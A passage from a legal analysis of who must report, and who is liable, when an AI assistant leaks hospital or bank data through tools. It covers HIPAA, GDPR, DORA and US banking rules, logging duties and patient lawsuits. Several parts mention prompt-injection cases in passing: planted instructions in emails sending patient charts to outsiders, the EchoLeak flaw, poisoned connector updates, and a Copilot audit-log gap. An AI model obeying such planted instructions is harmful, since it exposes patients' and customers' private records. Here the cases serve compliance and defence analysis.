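The second might also help with the agency problem under HIPAA, because adding a tool to a schedule looks more like amending the contract than directing the builder's work.

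Small hospitals will rarely get such terms from a large model vendor. They have a better chance of getting them from the builder, which can then choose a model vendor whose terms fit or leave web search out of the product.

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. Article 25 does not set out how the companies should share the cost of a leak. It also exempts tools that their makers release to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Many connectors on public marketplaces would be exempt.

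The duty also applies only to high-risk systems. The bank's assistant is unlikely to be one because it explains charges, though an assistant that scored customers' creditworthiness would be. The hospital's assistant is harder to classify. In 2017 the CJEU held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions can be a medical device, and AI in medical devices is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. The pharmacist's question might therefore bring the search company's contract within Article 25, while a request to summarise the ward's email would not. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

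## Who must report the leak, to whom and how fast

A contract can set a deadline for reporting a leak, and the law sets several more, which start at different times for different companies. Suppose on day 0 the model vendor's engineers notice that an assistant has been sending records to an address nobody recognises. The vendor knows the builder, its customer, but may not know which hospital or bank uses the product, so each company has to pass the news on to the next until it reaches one that can tell the patients or account holders.

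### The deadlines

The table gives outer limits. Most of these rules also require a firm to report sooner if it reasonably can.

| Rules | Supplier reports to its customer | Deploying firm reports to an authority | Deploying firm tells the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Within 60 days of discovery | HHS, within 60 days of discovery for 500 people or more; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year | Within 60 days of discovery |
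| GDPR | Without undue delay | Data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| DORA | As the contract requires | Financial supervisor, within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; then an update and a final report | Without undue delay, if a major incident affects their financial interests |
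| US 36-hour rule for banks | As soon as possible, if services fail for four hours or more | Bank's federal regulator, within 36 hours of determining that the incident qualifies | No duty |
| Regulation S-P | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | No duty | Within 30 days of becoming aware |
| Safeguards Rule | As the contract requires | FTC, within 30 days of discovery, for 500 consumers or more | No duty |
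| New York's Part 500 | As the contract requires | State regulator, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | No duty, but a separate state law allows 30 days |

State laws can set shorter deadlines than HIPAA's 60 days. Since January 2026, California has given businesses 30 days to notify residents, according to TechGDPR's *Digital omnibus*. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also notify the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying the residents.

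The 36-hour rule covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations, or probably will, so it is a poor fit for a leak like the one in the bank case, where the altered connector disrupted nothing. The bank would instead have to follow guidance that the banking agencies issued in 2005. That guidance calls for a bank to tell its regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, and to tell customers if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible.

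DORA suits this leak better, because a successful malicious intrusion into a bank's systems that may cause data loss generally counts as a major incident. If the connector ran on the hosting company's servers, however, the bank could argue that nobody had entered its own systems. A leak in which the assistant overshared without an attacker would be less likely to count as major.

According to Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident*, since 11 September 2026 one health care incident in the EU can trigger reports under the general cybersecurity directive, the medical device rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, as well as the GDPR. The shortest deadline is 24 hours, and it usually starts first for a company other than the hospital, often a data centre. Chatzitheodorou considers the first report a bigger practical risk than the timing, because regulators may judge every later account against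 it. If the model vendor's first email mentions 40 patients and the hospital later reports 4,000, the hospital will have to explain the difference.

### A 24-hour rule that does not cover leaks

The stricter Security Rule that HHS proposed in 2025 would give vendors 24 hours to report after activating their *contingency plan*, the plan for keeping records available after an emergency such as a fire, a system failure or a ransomware attack. A vendor whose assistant sends charts to a stranger while everything keeps running would have no reason to activate that plan. The proposal would leave the 60-day limit for reporting breaches unchanged, although people sometimes describe it as giving vendors 24 hours to report one.

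### The European proposal to allow more time

The GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting a breach to the regulator still applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and introducing a common reporting template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. A controller must now report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people, but under the proposal it would report only a breach likely to cause a high risk (LexBlog, 2025).

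The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the higher threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position the Council agreed in October allows 96 hours. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

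The change in threshold would matter more than the extra day. At present the regulator hears about some leaks that are not serious enough for the hospital to tell patients. Under the proposal the same threshold would apply to both reports, so if a hospital wrongly judged a leak to be minor, probably nobody outside the hospital would find out. The May draft would still require the hospital to document every breach, but a regulator would see that record only if it asked.

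### When the clock starts

Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the company knows about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the assistant sent charts to the same unfamiliar address every night in March and the builder first read its logs in June, HHS could date the discovery to March.

A company is legally treated as knowing what its employees and legal agents know, except for the person who committed the breach. If the builder is the hospital's legal agent, which depends mainly on whether the hospital could direct the builder's work, the hospital's 60 days start when the builder discovers the leak. Otherwise, they start when the builder tells the hospital.

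Suppose the model vendor discovers the leak on day 0 and both suppliers use all the time HIPAA allows:

| Who is a legal agent of its customer | Hospital's clock starts | Last day to tell patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither supplier | Day 120 | Day 180 |
| The builder only | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| The model vendor only | Day 60 | Day 120 |
| Both | Day 0 | Day 60 |

The first row is lawful only if each company had a good reason to take so long, because the basic duty is to report without unreasonable delay. In the last row, the vendor's deadline for telling the builder is also the hospital's deadline for telling patients, so the hospital could already be late when it first hears of the leak. Health providers raised a similar concern when HHS was writing the rule. In its commentary, reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS replied that an agent's knowledge resembles that of the hospital's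 own employee, and encouraged hospitals to set reporting deadlines in their BAAs. A clause that gives the builder five days to report, and requires it to set the same deadline for its suppliers, would remove most of the problem.

HHS also declined to require vendors to notify a named senior official at the hospital, reasoning that the parties already have ways to communicate. That is reasonable for the builder, but the model vendor has no such channel to the hospital. OpenAI had none to Services Australia, and its warning sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

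A vendor must report a leak even if it doesn't yet have all the details. HHS does not want it to delay the first notice while it gathers patients' names, and it must pass on further details even after the 60 days end. If it cannot tell which customers' records leaked, it may have to notify every customer that could be affected. A model vendor that serves hundreds of builders could end up alarming all of them over a leak at one hospital.

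The GDPR treats a supplier's knowledge differently. Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, which in principle happens when the processor tells it. The Madrid hospital's 72 hours would therefore normally start with the builder's message, even if the vendor already knew. The EDPB allows a short investigation first, and the hospital can send its report in stages. The builder should notify the hospital without waiting to assess the risk, which is the hospital's job.

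Under the 36-hour rule and Part 500, the reporting period starts when a firm *determines* that a reportable incident has occurred. This gives a slow firm more time than HIPAA's test does, although an examiner would want to know why the determination took so long. Regulation S-P is stricter, because its 30 days can start once unauthorised access is "reasonably likely" to have occurred.

### What counts as a breach

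HIPAA presumes that an improper use or disclosure of PHI is a breach. The hospital or its vendor can rebut this by showing a low probability that someone has compromised the information. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

1. the nature of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patient
2. who received or used it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
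4. how far the company has reduced the risk

The first factor counts against the hospital because the search query named Maria Ortiz and revealed her kidney disease. On the second, the search company is a safer recipient than a thief but may owe her no duty under HIPAA. On the third, the company's computers certainly received the query, though perhaps no person read it. The hospital could improve its position on the fourth by getting written confirmation that the company had deleted the query, and unless it gets that confirmation, the safer course is to notify her. With the confirmation, it could reasonably conclude that it need not notify her, but it would have to keep the assessment because it bears the burden of proof.

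Encryption would not exempt this leak from HIPAA's notification duty, which covers only "unsecured" PHI (in general, PHI that is not properly encrypted). A tool call normally travels encrypted, but the search company has to decrypt the query to answer it, so it receives the name in readable form.

The GDPR has no such presumption. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The controller then assesses how likely the breach is to harm people and how severe the harm could be. The EDPB accepts that a trustworthy recipient can lower the risk, so the Madrid hospital might not have to report the Ortiz query. If a planted instruction had sent Ortiz's whole chart to a criminal, the hospital would have to tell both her and the regulator.

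### A flaw the vendor fixed before anyone noticed

A vendor may announce that it has fixed a flaw on its own servers and found no sign that anyone exploited it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A hospital that used the product then has to decide whether it has anything to report.

A hospital apparently does not have to report a flaw that nobody has used, because the flaw has disclosed nothing and so there is no breach under either law. HIPAA's presumption of a breach applies only after an improper use or disclosure. Vendors must also report "security incidents" to their hospital customers, including failed attempts to access records, but a flaw that researchers tested only on their own accounts would not be an incident for the hospital. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting duty applies only to flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and it mostly covers products that customers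 install, not services that run entirely online.

A vendor's statement that it found "no evidence" of an attack provides strong reassurance only if the vendor searched complete logs for the whole time the flaw existed. If it deletes its logs after a month, the statement provides almost no reassurance. The hospital should therefore ask which records the vendor checked, how far back they went, and whether they would have shown an attack. A vendor can usually do this search much better than any one hospital because it can look for the same pattern across all its customers. If its answers are specific, the hospital can reasonably rely on them and keep a note of its reasons.

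If they are vague, the hospital needs its own records. Suppose those records show that in April the assistant summarised an email containing a planted instruction, but nobody logged the assistant's outgoing calls, so the hospital does not know whether a chart was leaked. It could argue that HIPAA's presumption does not apply because no one has established a disclosure. But if it stops investigating there, HHS could decide that reasonable diligence would have revealed one. Notifying the patients whose charts the assistant could have opened would be safer. The GDPR's test of reasonable certainty is more lenient here, although the regulator could still fine the hospital for inadequate security.

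Financial firms have less discretion when the evidence is unclear. Under the Safeguards Rule, unauthorised access to unencrypted customer information counts as acquisition unless the firm has reliable evidence to the contrary. Under Regulation S-P, a firm that cannot identify whose information an intruder reached must generally notify everyone whose sensitive information was on the system. With good logs, a brokerage might have to notify 12 customers instead of 40,000.

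### Who holds the records of tool calls

The company that carried out the tool call, usually the builder but sometimes the model vendor, can have the fullest record of it. The tool operator has a copy of what it received. The deploying firm's network logs show at most that something went to an outside address, not what it contained.

No regime in the table below mentions tool calls by name.

| Rules | What the firm must record | For how long |
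|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Activity in systems that hold or use electronic PHI | No period for raw logs; six years for required documents, such as a breach assessment |
| GDPR | Every breach, its effects and the response; no express duty to log tool calls | No longer than necessary |
| DORA | Events the firm selects, including access, changes and network traffic | A period the firm sets |
| Safeguards Rule | What authorised users do | No period |
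| Regulation S-P | Each unauthorised access the firm detects, and its response | Three years for brokers, five for advisers |
| Part 500 | Audit trails for detecting and responding to serious security events | Three years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only, once its duties apply | Events the system logs automatically | Six months |

HIPAA's Security Rule covers systems that use PHI as well as those that hold it. An AI assistant clearly uses PHI, so the better reading requires hospitals to log its tool calls, though a hospital that logs only which staff member opened which chart could claim to meet the rule's wording. HIPAA also entitles patients to a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, including improper ones. A hospital cannot compile that list without a record of its assistant's searches.

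Vendors often keep logs for much less time than a flaw can exist. Microsoft's standard audit log keeps entries for 180 days by default. When EchoLeak became public in June 2025, a customer that checked at once could see back to December 2024, which covered the months since researchers had found the flaw but little before that, and a customer that waited until August could no longer see the entries for January.

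Audit logs can also be incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Copilot could summarise a file without the usual audit entry if the user told it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed this without notifying customers. A planted instruction could presumably have had the same effect.

A complete log of tool calls would create another store of patient records that someone could steal. Some customers choose model vendors because they delete each request immediately, but those vendors then have nothing to search when someone discovers a flaw. A reasonable compromise is to keep each call's time, tool, destination and field names for several years, and its full text for a shorter period under tighter access. These records would usually show whether a patient's chart had left the system and where it went, but not always whose it was.

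The hospital should keep its own copy of the AI assistant's logs. The builder often has the best record of a leak but may also be at fault, so a hospital that waits until after the leak to ask for the logs depends on a company with good reason to be slow.

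## Lawsuits by patients and customers

Patients and customers often learn of a leak from the notice that the hospital or bank has to send them. Europeans can claim compensation under the GDPR. The United States has no general equivalent, and patients there cannot sue under HIPAA because Congress left its enforcement to HHS and the state attorneys general. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act gives bank customers no right to sue either, so American patients and customers usually have to sue under state law.

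### What American plaintiffs use instead

The most common claim is negligence, and HIPAA can still help show what reasonable care requires. In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014), a Connecticut medical practice had answered a subpoena by sending a patient's file to a court without telling her, and her former partner read it. The state's Supreme Court let her sue for negligence and ruled that HIPAA could help define the care the practice owed her. A patient in the hospital case could similarly point to the missing BAA with the search company. Many courts refuse to treat a HIPAA violation as automatic proof of negligence, because that would come close to creating the right to sue that Congress withheld.

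A patient may also claim that the hospital broke an express or implied promise of confidentiality. Such a claim rarely works against the builder, because the patient has no contract with it and business associate agreements (BAAs) often state that they give outsiders no rights.

Some state laws set a fixed sum for damages. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act allows $1,000 per patient for a negligent release, without proof of loss. For the 4,000 charts in the hospital case, that would be $4 million. A state appeals court narrowed the law in 2014, in a case about a stolen Sutter Health computer that held the records of more than four million patients. The court rejected the claim, worth about $4 billion, because the patients did not allege that anyone had looked at the records. A chart emailed to a thief would probably meet that requirement, but a query that only a search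 company's computers processed might not.

Under California's general privacy law, bank customers can claim roughly $100 to $800 each if poor security lets someone steal certain data, such as Social Security numbers. An account history without such details may not qualify. The state's wiretap law allows claims of $5,000 or more per violation without proof of damage, according to Privacy World (2025).

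### When nobody has misused the data

Even when a law sets a fixed sum for damages, a federal court can decide a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages for the false flags. The others could not, because the risk that their reports might be sent out later was not a concrete injury.

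A patient whose record has left through a tool is in a better position, since the record reached someone. But the Supreme Court also doubted, in a footnote, that sending data to the company that printed TransUnion's letters counted as a disclosure. In *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022), a debt collector had given a mailing company details of a man's debt for his son's medical treatment. A federal appeals court held that he had no concrete injury because the information had not become public. A hospital would make the same argument about its model vendor, and perhaps about a search company that only answered Maria Ortiz's query. That argument would not help the hospital if the chart had gone to a thief.

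Courts disagree about whether people are injured when their data is stolen but nobody has yet misused it. In 2023 the federal appeals court in New York held that the exposure of a Social Security number to a hacker was a concrete injury, while other courts look for signs of misuse, such as the data appearing for sale. Specific allegations help a suit proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Academy Mortgage Customers Advance Suit Over 2023 Data Breach* (2025) reports that a Utah judge let customers who had amended their complaint sue a lender over a breach affecting more than 284,000 people. A suit claiming that Google's Gemini assistant tracked users' email and chats failed, at least temporarily, because the plaintiffs gave too little detail about the data accessed or the harm they might face (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*).

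State courts do not have to follow the federal rule that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. If a defendant moves a case from state to federal court and the judge finds no such injury, the judge normally sends the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

### Eavesdropper or tool

California's wiretap law exempts the parties to a conversation. When a customer talks to a company through an AI service, the dispute is therefore whether the vendor counts as part of that company or as an eavesdropper.

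The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, describes two main tests for whether a vendor is a third party to a conversation. Under the *extension* test, a vendor that only records and analyses conversations for its client is like the client's tape recorder. Under the *capability* test, a vendor that can use the conversation for its own purposes is a third party. Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's and given her address and card number to ConverseNow's AI assistant, which she thought was Domino's own. The court chose the capability test and let her case proceed.

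The order also discusses several earlier cases, two of which resemble the hospital and bank cases closely.

| Case | Conversation | Early ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Yockey v. Salesforce* | Chats with the health provider Kaiser | Complaint inadequate in 2023; amended version accepted in 2024 |
| *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* | A call to Capital One's customer support | Allegations sufficient, 2024 |
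| *Tate v. VITAS* | Calls to a hospice provider | Claim can proceed, January 2025 |
| *Ambriz v. Google* | A call to Verizon | Claim can proceed, February 2025 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | A call to Domino's | Claim can proceed, August 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Calls to a company's support line | Claim can proceed, November 2025 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Calls to dental clinics | Dismissed, January 2026, with permission to refile |

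In several of the successful complaints, the plaintiffs alleged that the vendor actually used the conversations to improve its products. In Ambriz, Google argued that it only supplied a tool and did not train its model on the calls, but the court rejected both arguments, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A model vendor that promises not to train on customers' data may therefore still have to defend a suit. The first Yockey ruling gives such vendors some protection, because the judge applied the capability test and found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except serving Kaiser.

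VITAS, which faces a wiretapping and privacy lawsuit, is a hospice provider, not a software company (Mealey's, *Hospice Provider Can't Dodge Wiretapping, Privacy Lawsuit*, 2025). California's wiretapping law also covers anyone who helps or employs an eavesdropper, so a firm that deploys an assistant can be liable if its vendor eavesdrops.

Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, but proving them later can be much harder. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled for the defendant because the evidence showed at most that a chat vendor could read messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown (2025)). An assistant has to process a message to answer it, so it would be harder for its vendor to use that defence.

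The same appeals court ruled in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) that routine tracking of a visitor to a pet-supply website caused no concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the ruling threatens the capability test, because the mere ability to misuse data is not an injury. This seems too pessimistic for medical conversations, because the *Popa* ruling depended on the absence of embarrassing or private information, and the *Valencia* court adopted the capability test later that year.

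The federal Wiretap Act is less promising for plaintiffs. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the Lisota court accepted secret listening as a concrete injury but dismissed the claim. The Act exempts the ordinary business of communications providers, and RingCentral's business included transcribing and analysing calls because it sold an AI-powered phone service. A search company called by a hospital's assistant would have trouble qualifying for that exemption.

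California businesses hoped for a similar exemption from SB 690, a 2025 bill that would have ended private wiretap suits over conduct with a commercial business purpose. That version stalled, according to the law firm Fenwick. The version that Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) lists as signed in October ends private suits only under the "pen register" provisions, which concern devices that record whom people contact but not what they say.

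A wiretap claim fits the bank case well, because a customer who types a question believes the bank is reading it, while the builder and the model vendor receive it immediately. Clear notice and consent before the chat starts would remove most of the risk. The claim fits the hospital case poorly, because the pharmacist, not the patient, is talking to the assistant.

### Recording assistants in clinics

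Several suits concern Abridge, a company whose software records and transcribes what patients say in appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. KPBS (2025) reports that Jose Saucedo is suing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that the app sent audio to Abridge's servers and falsely stated in his notes that he had consented. The HIPAA Journal reports a federal suit against Sutter Health and another California provider under wiretap and medical-privacy laws.

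More lawsuits followed in November 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a claim under Pennsylvania's wiretap law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, where a parent alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. No court seems to have ruled on whether Abridge is an eavesdropper. In the Sutter and Dayton cases, the plaintiffs sued the health providers, although part of their complaint is about what the vendor did.

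A person may not have to be a customer to sue. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a July suit against Granola, a note-taking app, by someone who says another participant's copy recorded her online meetings. The seven patients whom the Ontario doctors discussed with Otter's assistant present had even less connection to the app, since they were not in the meeting.

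### Suing the supplier

The easiest supplier to sue over an ordinary leak is usually one that stored the data. In 2021 a federal court in South Carolina let donors pursue negligence claims against Blackbaud, which stored donor records for hospitals and charities, although the donors had dealt only with those organisations. In 2024 the same court refused to let them sue as a class, which makes small claims hard to pursue.

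Among lawsuits against vendors, the closest to a leak through a hidden tool path may be the one against Veradigm, a health technology company. Patients accuse it of sending Google information about visitors to a patient portal, and an Illinois judge found it plausible that this broke federal and state wiretap laws (Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking*). An assistant builder that sends patients' typed questions to a search company could face a similar claim.

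Settlements can be small for each person. Serviceaide's $1.8 million settlement, divided among 483,000 Catholic Health patients, comes to less than $4 each before lawyers' fees.

The theft of Drift's tokens has led to at least one lawsuit against Salesloft itself. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports that plaintiffs filed it in a Georgia federal court in October 2025 on behalf of more than 72,000 people. They also sued AppFolio, a Salesloft customer that provides software to property businesses. AppFolio told people that the incident might have exposed names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, according to ClassAction.org's *AppFolio Data Breach*. There seems to be no published ruling in the case.

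Most of the better-known suits concern other thefts from Salesforce customers in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) counted at least 14 suits against Salesforce, with TransUnion, Allianz Life, Farmers Insurance, Workday and Pandora among the co-defendants. But the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) attributes those breaches to attackers who deceived each customer directly, and does not mention Drift. The panel refused to group the suits into one national Salesforce case because each theft involved different employees and safeguards, but it did group the cases against TransUnion.

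In January 2026, a California judge combined 13 class actions against Salesforce, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce moved to dismiss the combined complaint in May, and the court set a hearing for 29 October (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*).

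The panel's reasoning would matter after a leak through a shared connector. If one poisoned update to the connector copied records from 200 hospitals, the common cause would favour a single case against the supplier. But the supplier could argue for 200 separate cases if each hospital had configured its assistant differently.

### A company answers for its chatbot

A firm that deploys an AI assistant is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

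The tribunal rejected that argument, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds no other court. It concerned bad information given to a customer, not a leak, and nobody sued the chatbot's supplier. Still, a bank would be making much the same argument if it said its assistant had chosen to send out an account history.

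### Who bears the loss

When several American companies are at fault, state law determines how much the plaintiff can collect from each. Suppose a jury awards patients $1 million, with $200,000 for financial costs and $800,000 for distress. It finds the hospital 40% at fault and the builder 60%, and the builder is insolvent.

| State's rule | Hospital pays |
|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the full award | $1,000,000 |
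| Each defendant owes only its share | $400,000 |
| California's rule for injury claims, if it applies to leaks | $520,000 |

California law makes each defendant liable for all of the plaintiff's financial losses but only for its own share of the damages for distress. A hospital that pays more than its share can usually seek the excess from the builder, subject to any cap or indemnity in their contract.

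Some states let a jury assign part of the fault to the data thief even if the thief is not in court, which can leave patients unable to collect that part. Other states make the company pay the thief's share too, because guarding against the thief was the company's job.

The maker of a malicious tool is clearly liable in principle, but a patient must first identify the publisher, and the name on a public marketplace may be false. The publisher may live abroad and have no money, and insurers do not normally cover deliberate theft. The marketplace would probably rely on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what others post, although courts could disagree about whether it covers a working program. Patients therefore usually sue the companies that allowed the tool into their systems.

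### The new European product liability rules

Under product liability law, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates these rules, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt them in national law. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from that date, so they will not cover a leak from an assistant released earlier unless a later update changes it substantially.

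The new EU Product Liability Directive now treats software as a product, including standalone AI systems and AI components inside other products, even if customers use it online, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would cover many public connectors. A builder that puts one into a paid assistant can still be liable for the connector's defects.

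A data leak alone does not qualify for compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Article 6 covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive's preamble distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data and adds that privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. If a patient's own health app wiped years of symptom notes, the patient could claim the cost of recovering them. If it sent the notes to a stranger but left the originals intact, the patient would have to claim under the GDPR instead. The directive probably doesn't cover corruption of a hospital's charts, because the hospital uses them professionally.

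Psychological harm could support a claim in a narrow set of cases. A patient who was diagnosed with depression after an assistant exposed their HIV test result could argue that poor security made the software defective, since the directive takes safety-related cybersecurity into account. The maker would answer that the real complaint was the privacy infringement, and no court has yet ruled on the question. If the claim succeeded, the maker could not use the thief's involvement to reduce what it owed, or a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

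The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. National law still governs how a patient suing for negligence can obtain the builder's logs.
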